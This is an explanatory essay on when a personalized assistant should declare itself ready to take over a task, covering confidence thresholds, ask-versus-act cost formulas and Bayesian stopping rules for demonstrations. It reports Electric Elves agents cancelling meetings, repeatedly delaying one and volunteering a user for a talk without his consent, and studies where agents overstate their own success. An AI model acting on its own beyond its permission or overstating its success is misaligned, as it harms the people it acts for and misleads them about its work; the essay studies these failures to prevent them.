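# When a personalized AI should declare it is ready to take over a task

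## What it means for an assistant to be ready

A personalized assistant is software that learns how one particular person does a task and then does it for them. It learns mostly by watching, and also from corrections and direct instructions. At first, the user does all the work. Later, if the learning has gone well, the assistant could do some or all of it alone, and somebody has to decide when it is ready. The assistant contributes to that decision by making a readiness declaration, a statement that it can do a named task alone, under stated conditions, at a stated error rate.

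*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes an early assistant that ran alongside a user's electronic calendar and learned how the user answered meeting invitations. The user could accept an invitation, decline it, ask for another time or agree to attend part of the meeting. The program stored each answer with thirty-two details of the situation, covering the meeting itself, any conflicting meetings, and how full the day and week were. For each new invitation, it found the five most similar past ones, used them to predict the user's answer, and showed the prediction with a confidence figure. A user who had come to trust the predictions could give the program full or partial control.

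An assistant of this kind might serve a user who receives about forty invitations a month. She declines most meetings before ten in the morning, accepts anything from her manager, and moves Friday afternoon meetings unless a client is coming. The assistant can learn these habits only from her answers, and it must work out when to start answering for her.

### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is one recorded case of the user doing the task, here an invitation and what she did with it. The *policy* is the rule the assistant uses to choose an answer to any invitation, including ones unlike those it has seen. It can be a statistical model or a page of written instructions. *Deferral* means handing a decision back to the user, in this case by leaving the invitation in her inbox.

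*Confidence* is the assistant's own estimate of the probability that an action, or a whole task, will turn out as she wants. Actual systems often use something cruder. Kozierok and Maes computed theirs from resemblance to past cases:

confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest remembered invitation that got the predicted answer, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one that got a different answer. Of the five closest cases, n₁ got the predicted answer and n₂ got a different one, leaving out any that are too far away to be relevant. Suppose the program predicts "accept", the nearest accepted invitation is at distance 2, the nearest declined one is at distance 6, and four of the five neighbours were acceptances. The confidence is then (1 − 0.5/6) × 1, or about 0.92. This number measures how much the new invitation resembles old ones. Checking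 its calibration, meaning whether 92 in 100 such predictions come true, requires a record of outcomes.

*Regret* is how much worse the assistant's policy does than the best possible policy, by the user's own standards. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it on a scale that people can read:

regret = (value of best policy − value of assistant's policy) ÷ (value of best policy − value of acting at random)

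A regret of zero means the assistant's answers are as good as possible, and a regret of one means they are no better than chance. If a month of perfect answers is worth 100 points to the user, random answers 20 and the assistant's answers 92, the regret is 8/80, or 0.1. An error rate counts wrongly declining a client and wrongly accepting a status meeting as one mistake each. Regret can weigh them differently, which is closer to what the user cares about, but it is harder to measure because nobody can look up the user's point values.

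### Competence, knowledge of it, and permission

An assistant can be good at answering invitations without being able to estimate reliably how good it is, and vice versa. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on three leading models of late 2025 attempted 100 software repair tasks, and the same models then estimated whether the repairs had worked. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time, but on reviewing the finished work they estimated a 77% chance of success on average. Newer models are also overconfident, to varying degrees. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers tasks done through a computer's command line, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for the least overconfident model and 41 for the most.

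An assistant can also be partly right about its own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested on 1,140 short programming tasks overestimated its success rate, yet most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Similarly, a calendar assistant might correctly sort invitations into easy and hard but greatly overestimate how often it would handle either kind correctly.

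*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also gives direct evidence that training can improve an agent's self-knowledge separately from its competence. The study rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its results. This made its confidence a usable early warning of failure without lowering its success rate. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but it improved much less clearly at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

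Permission to take over a task is separate from readiness, and only people can give it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as something its developers choose, whatever its abilities. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unsupervised on a narrow, simple job. So even a true declaration of readiness doesn't give the assistant permission to act. Our user may believe it and still prefer to answer her own invitations.

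### One answer and the whole task

Suppose the assistant is right about each invitation with probability 0.97. If it handles forty invitations a month and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a month without a mistake is 0.97^40, or about 30%. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to explain why long computer tasks fail so often, since the success probabilities of the steps multiply.

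How much harm an error does depends on whether the steps rely on each other. A wrong answer to one invitation doesn't affect the other thirty-nine, so the user can reasonably judge the assistant by its monthly error rate. If the task is to arrange a meeting, book the room and send the agenda, one missed step can ruin the whole task. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, found that on 100 long office tasks the agent made 76.9% of the possible progress on average but fully completed only 41.0%. Example runs showed omissions near the end, such as a field left unfilled or a final notification not sent.

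Multiplication also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but eventually one will differ. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) describe an experiment in which a researcher, hidden behind a screen, played a learning assistant called Turvy. One task was to add a heading with the author's surname and the year to each of 18 bibliography entries. After 4 examples, Turvy did nearly all the editing on the other 14, with about 4 mistakes that users had to correct. Turvy had learned to take a single word before the punctuation as the surname, so it selected only "Lehn" from "Kurt van Lehn", and the user had to explain that the surname had two words.

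A calendar assistant might receive its first invitation from another time zone, or its first from a lawyer. Its confidence about the usual Tuesday meeting is no evidence that it can handle either. A policy that has stopped changing is also weak evidence of readiness, because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, it may have settled only because the latest demonstrations were much alike. Readiness therefore has to include recognizing unfamiliar kinds of invitations and what the assistant will do with them.

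### What a complete declaration contains

A declaration that the user can act on has five parts. For the meeting assistant they might read like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer invitations to internal meetings by accepting, declining or proposing another time |
| Operating conditions | The sender has met with you before; the meeting lasts an hour or less and is at least two days away |
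| Expected error rate | About 3 answers in 100 that you would want changed |
| Certainty of that estimate | 95% certain that the rate is below 5 in 100, from a comparison on 600 invitations |
| When unsure | Leave the invitation unanswered and flag it |

Most of these elements have a precedent in *CAML* (Competency-Aware Machine Learning), a completed programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aimed to build learning systems with knowledge of their abilities, the conditions in which they acquired those abilities and the situations where they apply. DARPA found that existing systems could not communicate, among other things, how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. One intended use of the work was deciding how much autonomy to grant a system.

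People tend to confuse the third and fourth parts. An assistant that matched the user on 29 of 30 invitations and one that matched her on 580 of 600 have the same observed error rate, about 3 in 100. At 95% certainty, though, the first record rules out only error rates above roughly 15 in 100, while the second rules out anything above 5. Trinh and colleagues separate tolerated error from required certainty by defining a robot as having seen enough when the probability that its regret is at most ε reaches α. The two values are chosen separately, and a strict choice of one can make it easy to miss a lax choice of the other. In their study with human participants, they set α at 0.95 but ε at 0.3, almost a third of the way from the best policy to random behaviour.

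An assistant can honestly declare itself ready sooner if it narrows the operating conditions, but it will then defer more often. Conditions that are too narrow make the assistant useless, since one that is ready only for the weekly team meeting saves nobody much time.

### Declaring too early and too late

Trinh and colleagues name the two errors the robot can make. It makes a false positive if it declares that it has seen enough demonstrations while its regret is still above the limit, and a false negative if it keeps asking for demonstrations when its regret is already low enough.

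Declaring readiness too early harms more people than declaring it too late. When the meeting assistant declares too early, it sends wrong answers under the user's name, which harms her, the colleague whose meeting falls through and the client who got a refusal. Some of these errors are hard to catch, because a wrongly declined meeting leaves nothing on the calendar. When the assistant declares too late, only the user is affected, because she spends time on invitations that the software could have handled. Nobody complains about the lost time, since the assistant just seems to be still learning.

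Which error is worse depends on whether there is time to repair it. Kozierok and Maes suggested that a user might let the program act unchecked only if the meeting was at least a certain time away and the confidence was high enough. The time condition limits the damage as much as the confidence condition does. The usual scoring of readiness methods doesn't account for this. Trinh and colleagues rate theirs by the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that counts a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. That is a fair way to compare methods on simulated grid worlds, but it would be a poor guide for someone who can easily spare ten minutes a week and cannot risk snubbing a client.

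### Why a benchmark score does not settle it

General tests of computer use have become demanding, and agents do well on them. Tencent's agent scores 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set. In such tests, a program inspects the computer's final state to decide whether the task succeeded. No such program exists for deciding whether a particular user should accept an 8:30 meeting with the finance team. The right answer is the one she wants, and another user with an identical calendar might want the opposite. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, in a conceptual model not yet tested, that the same living room calls for different behaviour depending on whether it is one's own or somebody else's. Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps her passwords in Firefox, so an order from an online shop may go through only in that browser. An agent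 that picks the more common browser then fails at a task it is able to do.

An average over many users or tasks also hides how much results vary. Kozierok and Maes tested their program on simulated users with assigned habits, and its predictions improved over time, but the agents faced quite different jobs. One user had very simple habits, two had complex and idiosyncratic ones, and another had unusual preferences but received many similar requests, which made her easier to predict. Real calendars are presumably messier. Averages also hide variation across repeated runs of a single task. *UI-Mate* notes that an agent that sometimes guesses an unstated convention correctly can have the same mean score as one that gets it right consistently, and only the consistent agent is ready to work unsupervised.

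A personalized assistant also has few examples to work with. A benchmark can have hundreds of tasks, and its makers can always add more. Our user would take fifteen months to produce the 600 invitations that the sample declaration relies on, and she may have changed jobs by then.

The user's own answers are also an imperfect standard. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, eleven participants taught a simulated robot in two simple environments, and on average 14% of their demonstrations in one and 8% in the other were worse than the best available action. Some participants had chosen the goals themselves. If our user answers 8% of invitations in a way she would regret on reflection, an assistant that always did what she really wanted would disagree with her record 8% of the time, while one that matched it perfectly would have learned her mistakes. Agreement with the user is the most practical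 measure, but it is a substitute for measuring what she would regret.

### Agents taught from one demonstration

Until recently, these questions mattered mainly to researchers, because teaching software a personal routine took either programming or long observation. That changed in 2025 and 2026. Li and colleagues at Microsoft turned one human recording of each task into step-by-step instructions, and their agent completed 60% of 20 computer tasks that three leading agents had all failed. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that converts recordings of people's computer work into written skills, which transferred between the models tested.

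Products later included such features. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026), OpenAI released one for Codex, its agent app, on 18 June 2026. The user performs a workflow once on a Mac, and Codex drafts a reusable skill from it. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar feature for Claude, in which the user records for up to about ten minutes and reviews the proposed skill before saving it.

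One demonstration helps an agent a good deal, but the agent often still fails. On 33 office tasks, a demonstration raised the full success rate of Tencent's agent from 17.2% to 35.4%, so nearly two in three runs still fell short of full success. The conditions were also favorable, because each demonstration came from a stronger agent's successful run on the same task. On another set of 30 tasks, a demonstration improved the score on 18 and lowered it on 4, perhaps because the agent misapplied the recorded procedure or the screen no longer matched it.

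According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation, the skill that Codex drafts covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. That is a fair part of a readiness declaration, but it doesn't include an expected error rate or any measure of certainty. OpenAI also advises users to add hidden preferences that matter afterwards, such as naming conventions and decision points, and Anthropic suggests explaining the reasons for each choice while recording. These are sensible ways to get more out of one example, but they don't produce an error rate, because the only recorded case was used to write the policy and there is no second case to test it on.

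## Confidence thresholds and the costs of acting, asking and waiting

Once an assistant has seen more than a few cases, it can judge whether it is ready for each new one instead of declaring itself ready for the whole task at once. Kozierok and Maes's calendar program compares its confidence about each invitation with limits, then acts, suggests an answer or stays silent. The hard parts are choosing the limits and deciding what the assistant should do when it asks a question and nobody replies.

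### The tell-me and do-it thresholds

Maes and Kozierok, in *Learning Interface Agents*, set out the full design, which they also used for an assistant that files email. Of the five past cases behind each prediction, the nearer ones count for more. In measuring how near a case is, the program gives a feature more weight if it has gone together with the user's answers in the past. If she nearly always accepts her manager's invitations, the manager's name as sender weighs heavily. The program then compares its confidence in the prediction with two thresholds:

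- Above a "tell-me" threshold, it shows the prediction as a suggestion.
- Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it sends the answer without asking and lists it in a report that the user can read later.

Afterwards it stores the invitation together with the answer the user gave or approved.

The user sets both thresholds and can set them separately for each kind of action. Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

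Suppose three of the five nearest cases are acceptances, the closest at distance 3, and two are refusals, the closest at distance 4.5. By the confidence formula given earlier, the program's confidence in "accept" is [1 − (3/3) ÷ (4.5/2)] × 5/5, or about 0.56. If the user has set the thresholds for acceptances at 0.3 and 0.8, the program suggests accepting and leaves the decision to her. A later, similar invitation has four acceptances among its five nearest cases, the closest at distance 1.5, and one refusal at distance 6. Confidence is then [1 − (1.5/4) ÷ (6/1)] × 5/5, or 0.94, and the program accepts on its own. If the same numbers had favoured refusing and the user had set the do-it threshold for refusals at 0.95, the program would only have suggested refusing.

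The program's confidence is also lower for unfamiliar invitations. It ignores remembered cases more than 12 away, so if only two of the five neighbours are within that distance, the last factor in the formula drops to 2/5. Disagreement among the neighbours lowers confidence too. For example, if one neighbour at distance 2 was accepted and the other four got different answers, the nearest of them at distance 5, the formula gives 1 − 2 ÷ 1.25, which is −0.6. The program treats negative results as zero.

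The simulated users in Kozierok and Maes's test were a research group of a professor, her director and six students. All seven assistants ended up assigning high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. Kozierok and Maes proposed showing each user a graph of past predictions, marked right or wrong, to help her set the thresholds sensibly.

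This is encouraging, but Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people because they are inconsistent. A threshold set by eye also rests on little evidence. Their graph for a typical assistant covers about 50 predictions. If 25 of them lie above the do-it threshold and all are right, the true error rate above it could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University was building a calendar assistant in the same years. Their program, CAP (Calendar Apprentice), learned general rules from past cases and used them to predict details such as a meeting's place, length and day of the week. By 1994 the group had about five user-years of experience with CAP, which had learned several thousand rules, and the rules kept changing as it learned. Kozierok and Maes credited the project with evidence that learning assistants often outperform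 hand-coded ones. They saw an advantage in their own program's estimate of how good each suggestion was, because a threshold requires such an estimate. They also expected users' habits to change, particularly at a university, where schedules change often. Their program deleted its oldest cases once its memory was full, which kept the record current but also small.

Even when an assistant is highly confident of the right answer, the user may not want the assistant to give it. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, compared a confidence-based calendar assistant with one that also learned what sort of help each user wanted: a warning, a suggestion or an action on her behalf, with or without an interruption. They used 39 sets of recorded interactions, based on the preferences of 12 people they had interviewed. The confidence-based assistant gave the expected kind of help 60%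 of the time, compared with 70% for the one that also learned users' preferences. The difference was clearest when a user wanted only a warning about a frequent problem. The confidence-based assistant made a suggestion or acted instead, because assistants have the most data on frequent problems. The test measured agreement with what people had said they wanted, which may differ from what they would like in daily use. Still, the result is a reason to let users set a do-it threshold so high that the assistant never crosses it.

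### Where the threshold should lie

Maes and Kozierok let the user decide where to set the thresholds. Decision theory can set them better if she can put rough numbers on how bad mistakes and interruptions are for her. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft research program that examined each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the possible benefits and harms, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

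Horvitz starts from four outcomes, since the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a value to the user, called its utility. If p is the probability that she wants the service, then

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

and the expected utility of not acting has the same form. Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and the threshold is the point where they cross. Solving for it gives

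threshold = harm of acting when unwanted ÷ (harm of acting when unwanted + gain from acting when wanted)

If an unwanted appointment window harms the user three times as much as a wanted one helps her, the program should open the window only when p, the probability that she wants it, is above 0.75.

The meeting assistant faces a slightly different choice, because somebody has to answer the invitation. Suppose that asking the user costs her c minutes and always produces the right answer, that a wrong action costs L minutes in all, and that p is now the probability that the assistant's answer is right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and asking has a cost of c. Acting is cheaper when

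p > 1 − c/L

With c at one minute, the threshold depends heavily on what a mistake costs:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Act when p is above | Highest error rate worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.80 | 1 in 5 |
| 20 minutes | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 500 minutes | 0.998 | 1 in 500 |

A mistake might take 20 minutes to fix if the user has to apologize to a colleague and find a new time, or 500 minutes if the user has to repair relations with a client. Acting loses less time on average than asking when the error rate is below c/L, so the user can compare this ratio directly with the error rate in a readiness declaration. The sample declaration shown earlier, with about 3 errors in 100 and 95% certainty of fewer than 5, just meets the standard for 20-minute mistakes, but its error rate is fifteen times the limit for 500-minute mistakes.

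A personal assistant will rarely have enough evidence to meet the strictest standard. An unbroken run of 59 correct answers supports a success rate of 0.95 at 95% certainty. A rate of 0.998 requires a run of about 1,500, which is over three years of our user's invitations. When mistakes are serious enough to require that rate, excluding those cases from the operating conditions makes more sense than waiting for enough confidence.

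Few people know how many minutes they lose when a meeting is wrongly declined, but the formula can also be used to work out that figure from a threshold. A user who sets the do-it threshold at 0.9, when a question takes her a minute, is assuming that a mistake takes ten minutes of her time. If that estimate seems wrong to her, the threshold needs adjusting.

Asking is also less reliable than the formula assumes. If the user answers wrongly one time in a hundred, and her mistakes waste as much time as the assistant's, the expected loss from asking is c + 0.01 × L. The threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.94 for 20-minute mistakes and from 0.998 to 0.988 for 500-minute mistakes. In the second case, she loses more time on average to her own errors than to answering. She may reasonably reject this adjustment, since many people mind a mistake made in their name more than one they made themselves.

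The same reasoning explains why Maes and Kozierok needed two thresholds. Suppose the user takes one minute to handle an invitation from scratch and a quarter of a minute to read and confirm a suggestion. If the suggestion is wrong, she handles the invitation from scratch. A suggestion then takes her 0.25 + (1 − p) × 1 minutes on average, against one minute without it, so it is worth showing when p is above 0.25. Acting beats suggesting only when (1 − p) × 20 is less than 0.25 + (1 − p), which means a p above about 0.987. Quick confirmation therefore raises the do-it threshold from 0.95, because acting correctly saves her only the quarter of a minute she would spend confirming a correct suggestion. The calculation assumes that she notices wrong suggestions. If she confirms them without reading, suggesting is as risky as acting and takes more of her time.

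All of these results depend on p being accurate. An assistant that reports 0.96 when its true success rate is 0.85 will act in cases where a mistake would lose the user 20 minutes. Each of those cases loses the user three minutes on average, to save them a one-minute question.

### Whole tasks and further demonstrations

Applying a confidence threshold to each step separately can give the wrong result for a multi-step task. For example, an assistant might arrange a meeting, book the room and send the agenda, getting each step right with probability 0.98. If an error loses the user 20 minutes, the expected loss per step is 0.4 minutes. This is less than the one minute a question would take, so the assistant never asks. But the chance that all three steps are right is only about 0.94, and the expected loss over the whole task is about 1.2 minutes. A one-minute review of everything just before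 the agenda goes out would be worth the interruption if it caught the errors.

When the cases are separate invitations, an average error rate can mislead too. Suppose a user gets 30 invitations a month and the assistant's overall error rate is 3%. It is right with probability 0.999 on 27 of them and 0.71 on the other three. If the assistant answers all 30 without asking, the user loses about 18 minutes a month to mistakes, compared with the 30 minutes she would spend answering them herself. If it can tell which three are doubtful and asks about those, the total falls to about three and a half minutes. Most of the benefit comes from asking about the right cases, and a declaration that gives only an average error rate doesn't show whether the assistant can identify them.

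The value of further demonstrations depends on how much time they save later. Suppose 40 similar invitations lie ahead and the assistant is right with probability 0.90. At a threshold of 0.95 it asks about all of them, which takes 40 minutes. If extra demonstrations raise the probability to 0.94, the assistant still asks every time and the user saves nothing. At 0.97 it starts to act, and the expected time lost per invitation falls from 1 minute to 0.6, an expected saving of 16 minutes. If ten one-minute examples were enough to reach that level, they would save more time than they took. An assistant that evaluated demonstrations one at a time might find no benefit in the next one and stop too soon, even though ten more would have taken it over the threshold. Methods that compute a bound on regret from the demonstrations give a better idea of how many more it needs.

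Each question the user answers while the assistant is below the threshold also serves as a demonstration. The assistant gets very few demonstrations once it passes the threshold, because the user answers fewer invitations herself, and it learns about its mistakes only if she notices and corrects them. An occasional question about a case the assistant could have handled takes her a minute and shows whether its confidence is still justified, but an assistant that follows a pure threshold rule never asks one. It can also start acting as soon as its confidence passes the threshold, without telling the user, which she may find unsettling.

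### Electric Elves and the unanswered question

The formula assumes that the user replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what happened when users didn't reply to Electric Elves, a system that helped run the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California. Adjustable autonomy is their term for software that changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes. Each member of the group had a software agent named Friday, which could delay or cancel a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer the user to give a research talk, and order lunch. Friday communicated through the user's workstation, mobile phone or handheld computer, and some of the handhelds had a GPS device attached.

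The researchers first followed CAP and had Friday learn decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no rules, from its user's choices. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It learned one tree from the first set of answers to choose the action, and another from the second set to choose whether to act or ask. Because permission was a learned rule, Friday could extend it to situations the user had never considered.

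Early tests went well, but the researchers noticed that when Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. They added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted on its own if the user had not replied. Performance improved, but when they left the system running around the clock, it failed in four memorable ways.

Tambe's AI assistant, Friday, cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. Neither of its decision trees accounted for how serious a mistake would be, so a meeting with the director had no more protection than a chat with a colleague. A single confidence threshold has the same flaw. If the user sets it high enough to protect meetings with the director, the assistant will constantly ask about everything else. When an overbroad rule and its confidence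 score are based on the same few examples, the score may also be high in the cases the rule gets wrong.

Pynadath's software assistant, Friday, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a question to him timed out. The program had asked because it was not fit to decide, and five minutes later it had no new information about whether to cancel. A threshold determines when to ask, but not what to do if no answer comes. In that case, the safest available action is a better default than the most likely one.

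Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The delays added up to about four hours and greatly annoyed the other participants. Higher confidence would not have helped, because the program was applying a learned rule correctly and each delay was reasonable on its own. It needed to count the delays it had already made and plan ahead, so that it would choose one long postponement instead.

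Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had again generalized from a few examples and acted when a question timed out. The time limit was especially unsuitable for this decision. Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took five minutes on average to answer a question at their workstation, an hour on a handheld, and about two days to decide whether to present. If reply times follow the exponential distribution they assumed, 63% of replies would arrive within five minutes at the workstation, 8% on the handheld, and fewer than 1 in 500 for presentations.

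The researchers thought decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all this, but only with a very large amount of training data. A personal assistant doesn't have that much data, and its user would have to put up with its mistakes while it collected more.

### Putting a price on waiting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a calculation. Besides the quality of the user's decision and of the agent's, it includes the probability of a reply at each moment and the cost of keeping other people waiting. The value of asking, waiting up to T minutes and then acting is the sum of two parts:

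- for each moment before T, the probability of a reply then × (quality of the user's decision − cost of waiting until then)
- the probability of no reply by T × (quality of the agent's decision − cost of waiting until T)

Suppose five people are waiting in a room and the user takes five minutes on average to reply. Asking then wastes about 25 person-minutes. If the agent's guess is right with probability 0.7 and a wrong guess wastes 60 person-minutes, guessing wastes 18 on average, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess wastes 100, the average loss from guessing rises to 30 and the agent should ask. If the agent had sent the question half an hour before the meeting, waiting for the reply would have wasted almost no time, and it should have asked in either case.

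If the cost of waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting until the user replies. If the expected wait was five minutes at the start, it is still five minutes after ten minutes of silence, so the comparison between waiting and acting hasn't changed. A fixed limit of five minutes ignores the two changes that would justify taking the decision back. The cost of waiting may start to grow faster, as it does when a room full of people is losing patience, or a reply may become less likely, perhaps because the user has left the building.

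The agent can also buy time by postponing the meeting. This is most useful when a reply is moderately likely. A user who is about to answer makes the postponement unnecessary, and one who won't answer makes it pointless. The researchers put rough estimates for their own group into the model and compared several strategies, scoring each by its expected value:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
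|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting where she is a passive participant, user away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and then waiting forever did far worse than these, with a score of −277 in the mildest case. The scores depend on the researchers' assumptions, including a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact values. Asking helps a lot when the user is at her desk but not at all when she is away from a large meeting where she is barely needed, so an agent with one fixed strategy will sometimes do badly, however well it is tuned.

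The researchers used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy for each situation. This model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward or penalty for every step. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states. It penalized Friday for rescheduling, for making people wait, for misjudging whether the user would come, and for interrupting her, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a box on her screen. A fourth rescheduling of the same meeting had an infinite penalty, which ruled out another run of 50 delays. A standard algorithm then found the best action in each state, taking into account what might follow.

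This version was in daily use from June to December 2000, and ten people used it heavily. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

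The comparison has weaknesses. The users belonged to the researchers' own group, the two versions never ran side by side, and the researchers had designed the second one with the four failures in mind. The researchers also treated every user reply as correct. Users adapted to the software too, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting. But the failures had clear causes, and the new model addressed each of them directly, so the explicit costs plausibly explain the improvement.

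The researchers set those costs by hand. When they varied the main ones, small changes around the chosen values made little difference to Friday's behaviour, but small changes elsewhere in the range could alter it a great deal. Friday asked most often when the cost of rescheduling was moderate. When that cost was low, Friday could safely decide to postpone, and when it was very high, Friday could safely decide not to. An assistant that has stopped asking questions may therefore have become better at the task, or it may be working with different costs.

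Some users wanted more control than a set of costs gave them, so the researchers let them add fixed rules. A user could forbid Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, or to act without her in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planning algorithm then found the best strategy that never broke these rules. For our user, the rule "never decline a client without asking me" is easier to state than the cost of offending a client, and it holds even if the assistant's confidence is wrong.

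One of the group's tasks turned out not to need the full model. Friday agents bid on behalf of their users for slots to present at research meetings, and another agent decided when to close the bidding and choose a speaker, or left the choice to the team leader. The meetings were all alike, so a delay did the same harm each time, and the bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the leader and then acted. On the records of three past auctions, this code closed the bidding within hours of when the full model had.

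## Judging whether enough demonstrations have been seen

A confidence threshold lets an assistant deal with invitations one at a time, but it never leads the assistant to declare itself ready for the whole task. To do that, the assistant has to judge whether it has seen enough answers to infer what the user wants, including in cases that haven't come up yet. Demonstration sufficiency means that the demonstrations so far support a high-confidence claim of good performance. Trinh and colleagues turned this idea into a stopping rule for robots. The robot considers many possible accounts of what its teacher values and calculates how badly its policy would do if each were true. It stops asking for demonstrations once the policy does well under nearly all of these accounts.

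### Inferring what the user values

A choice rarely reveals the reason for it. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who shows a robot where a vase goes by placing it in the centre of a table. She may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behaviour to a reward function, which says how much each situation is worth to the person. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the Bayesian version gives each one a probability and updates it with every demonstration:

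P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

R is a reward function, D is the set of demonstrations, and P(R) is the probability of R before any demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues give all candidate reward functions the same P(R). They build each reward function by giving a weight to every item on a list of features. For the meeting assistant, the features might be the hour, the sender and the type of meeting.

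P(D | R) is the probability that a user with those values would have acted as she did. It is the product, over all demonstrations, of

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ sum over all actions b of exp(β × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the value, under R, of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliably the user picks the better action. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she almost always picks the better action. If β is 2 and one of two actions is worth one point more, she picks it 88% of the time.

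Suppose our user declines a 9 a.m. status meeting. Under reward function A she wants her mornings free, and under B she dislikes status meetings. Both predict the refusal equally well, so A and B stay equally probable however many morning status meetings she refuses. Then she accepts a 2 p.m. status meeting. If accepting is worth a point more than declining under A and a point less under B, her answer had a probability of 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second such acceptance raises it to 0.98. Trinh and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small test, where robots given ambiguous demonstrations requested more demonstrations than robots given informative ones.

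### The stopping rule

There are infinitely many possible weightings, so the robot draws a sample of them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves from one candidate to another and visits the probable ones most often. After each new demonstration it goes through four steps:

1. It finds the most probable reward function and computes the best policy for it. This is the policy it would use.
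2. For each sampled reward function, it computes that policy's regret, on the scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is acting at random.
3. It sorts the regrets and reads off a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile.
4. If that figure is at or below the user's limit, it declares that it has seen enough. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

The scale matters because multiplying every reward by ten changes none of the user's choices but makes raw regret ten times larger. The quantile in the third step is the value-at-risk, a measure from finance. At level α, it is the loss that the true loss stays at or below with probability α. The whole rule is then

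value-at-risk of regret at level α ≤ ε

where ε is the largest regret the user will tolerate. The comparison is with the best policy for each reward function, so the user's own slips don't become the standard.

In the example, suppose the assistant adopts the policy that suits A. This policy would have a regret of 0.4 if B were true, and the user's limit is 0.1. After the first afternoon acceptance, about 120 of 1,000 sampled reward functions are B, so the 95th percentile of regret is 0.4 and the assistant keeps watching. After the second, about 18 are B, so the 95th percentile is zero and the assistant declares itself ready. There is still about a 2% chance of a regret of 0.4, which the user accepted by asking for 95% certainty.

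A sample gives only an estimate of the percentile. With 1,000 samples the obvious choice is the 950th smallest regret, but this lies above the true 95th percentile only about 46% of the time. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced this kind of bound, use a later one in the sorted list:

position = Nα + z × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

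N is the number of samples, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, or 960.8, so the robot uses the 961st smallest regret. The formula relies on a normal approximation. The exact binomial probability of lying above the true percentile is 94.0% for the 961st smallest regret and 95.7% for the 962nd, so the robot would need to use the 962nd to have at least 95% confidence.

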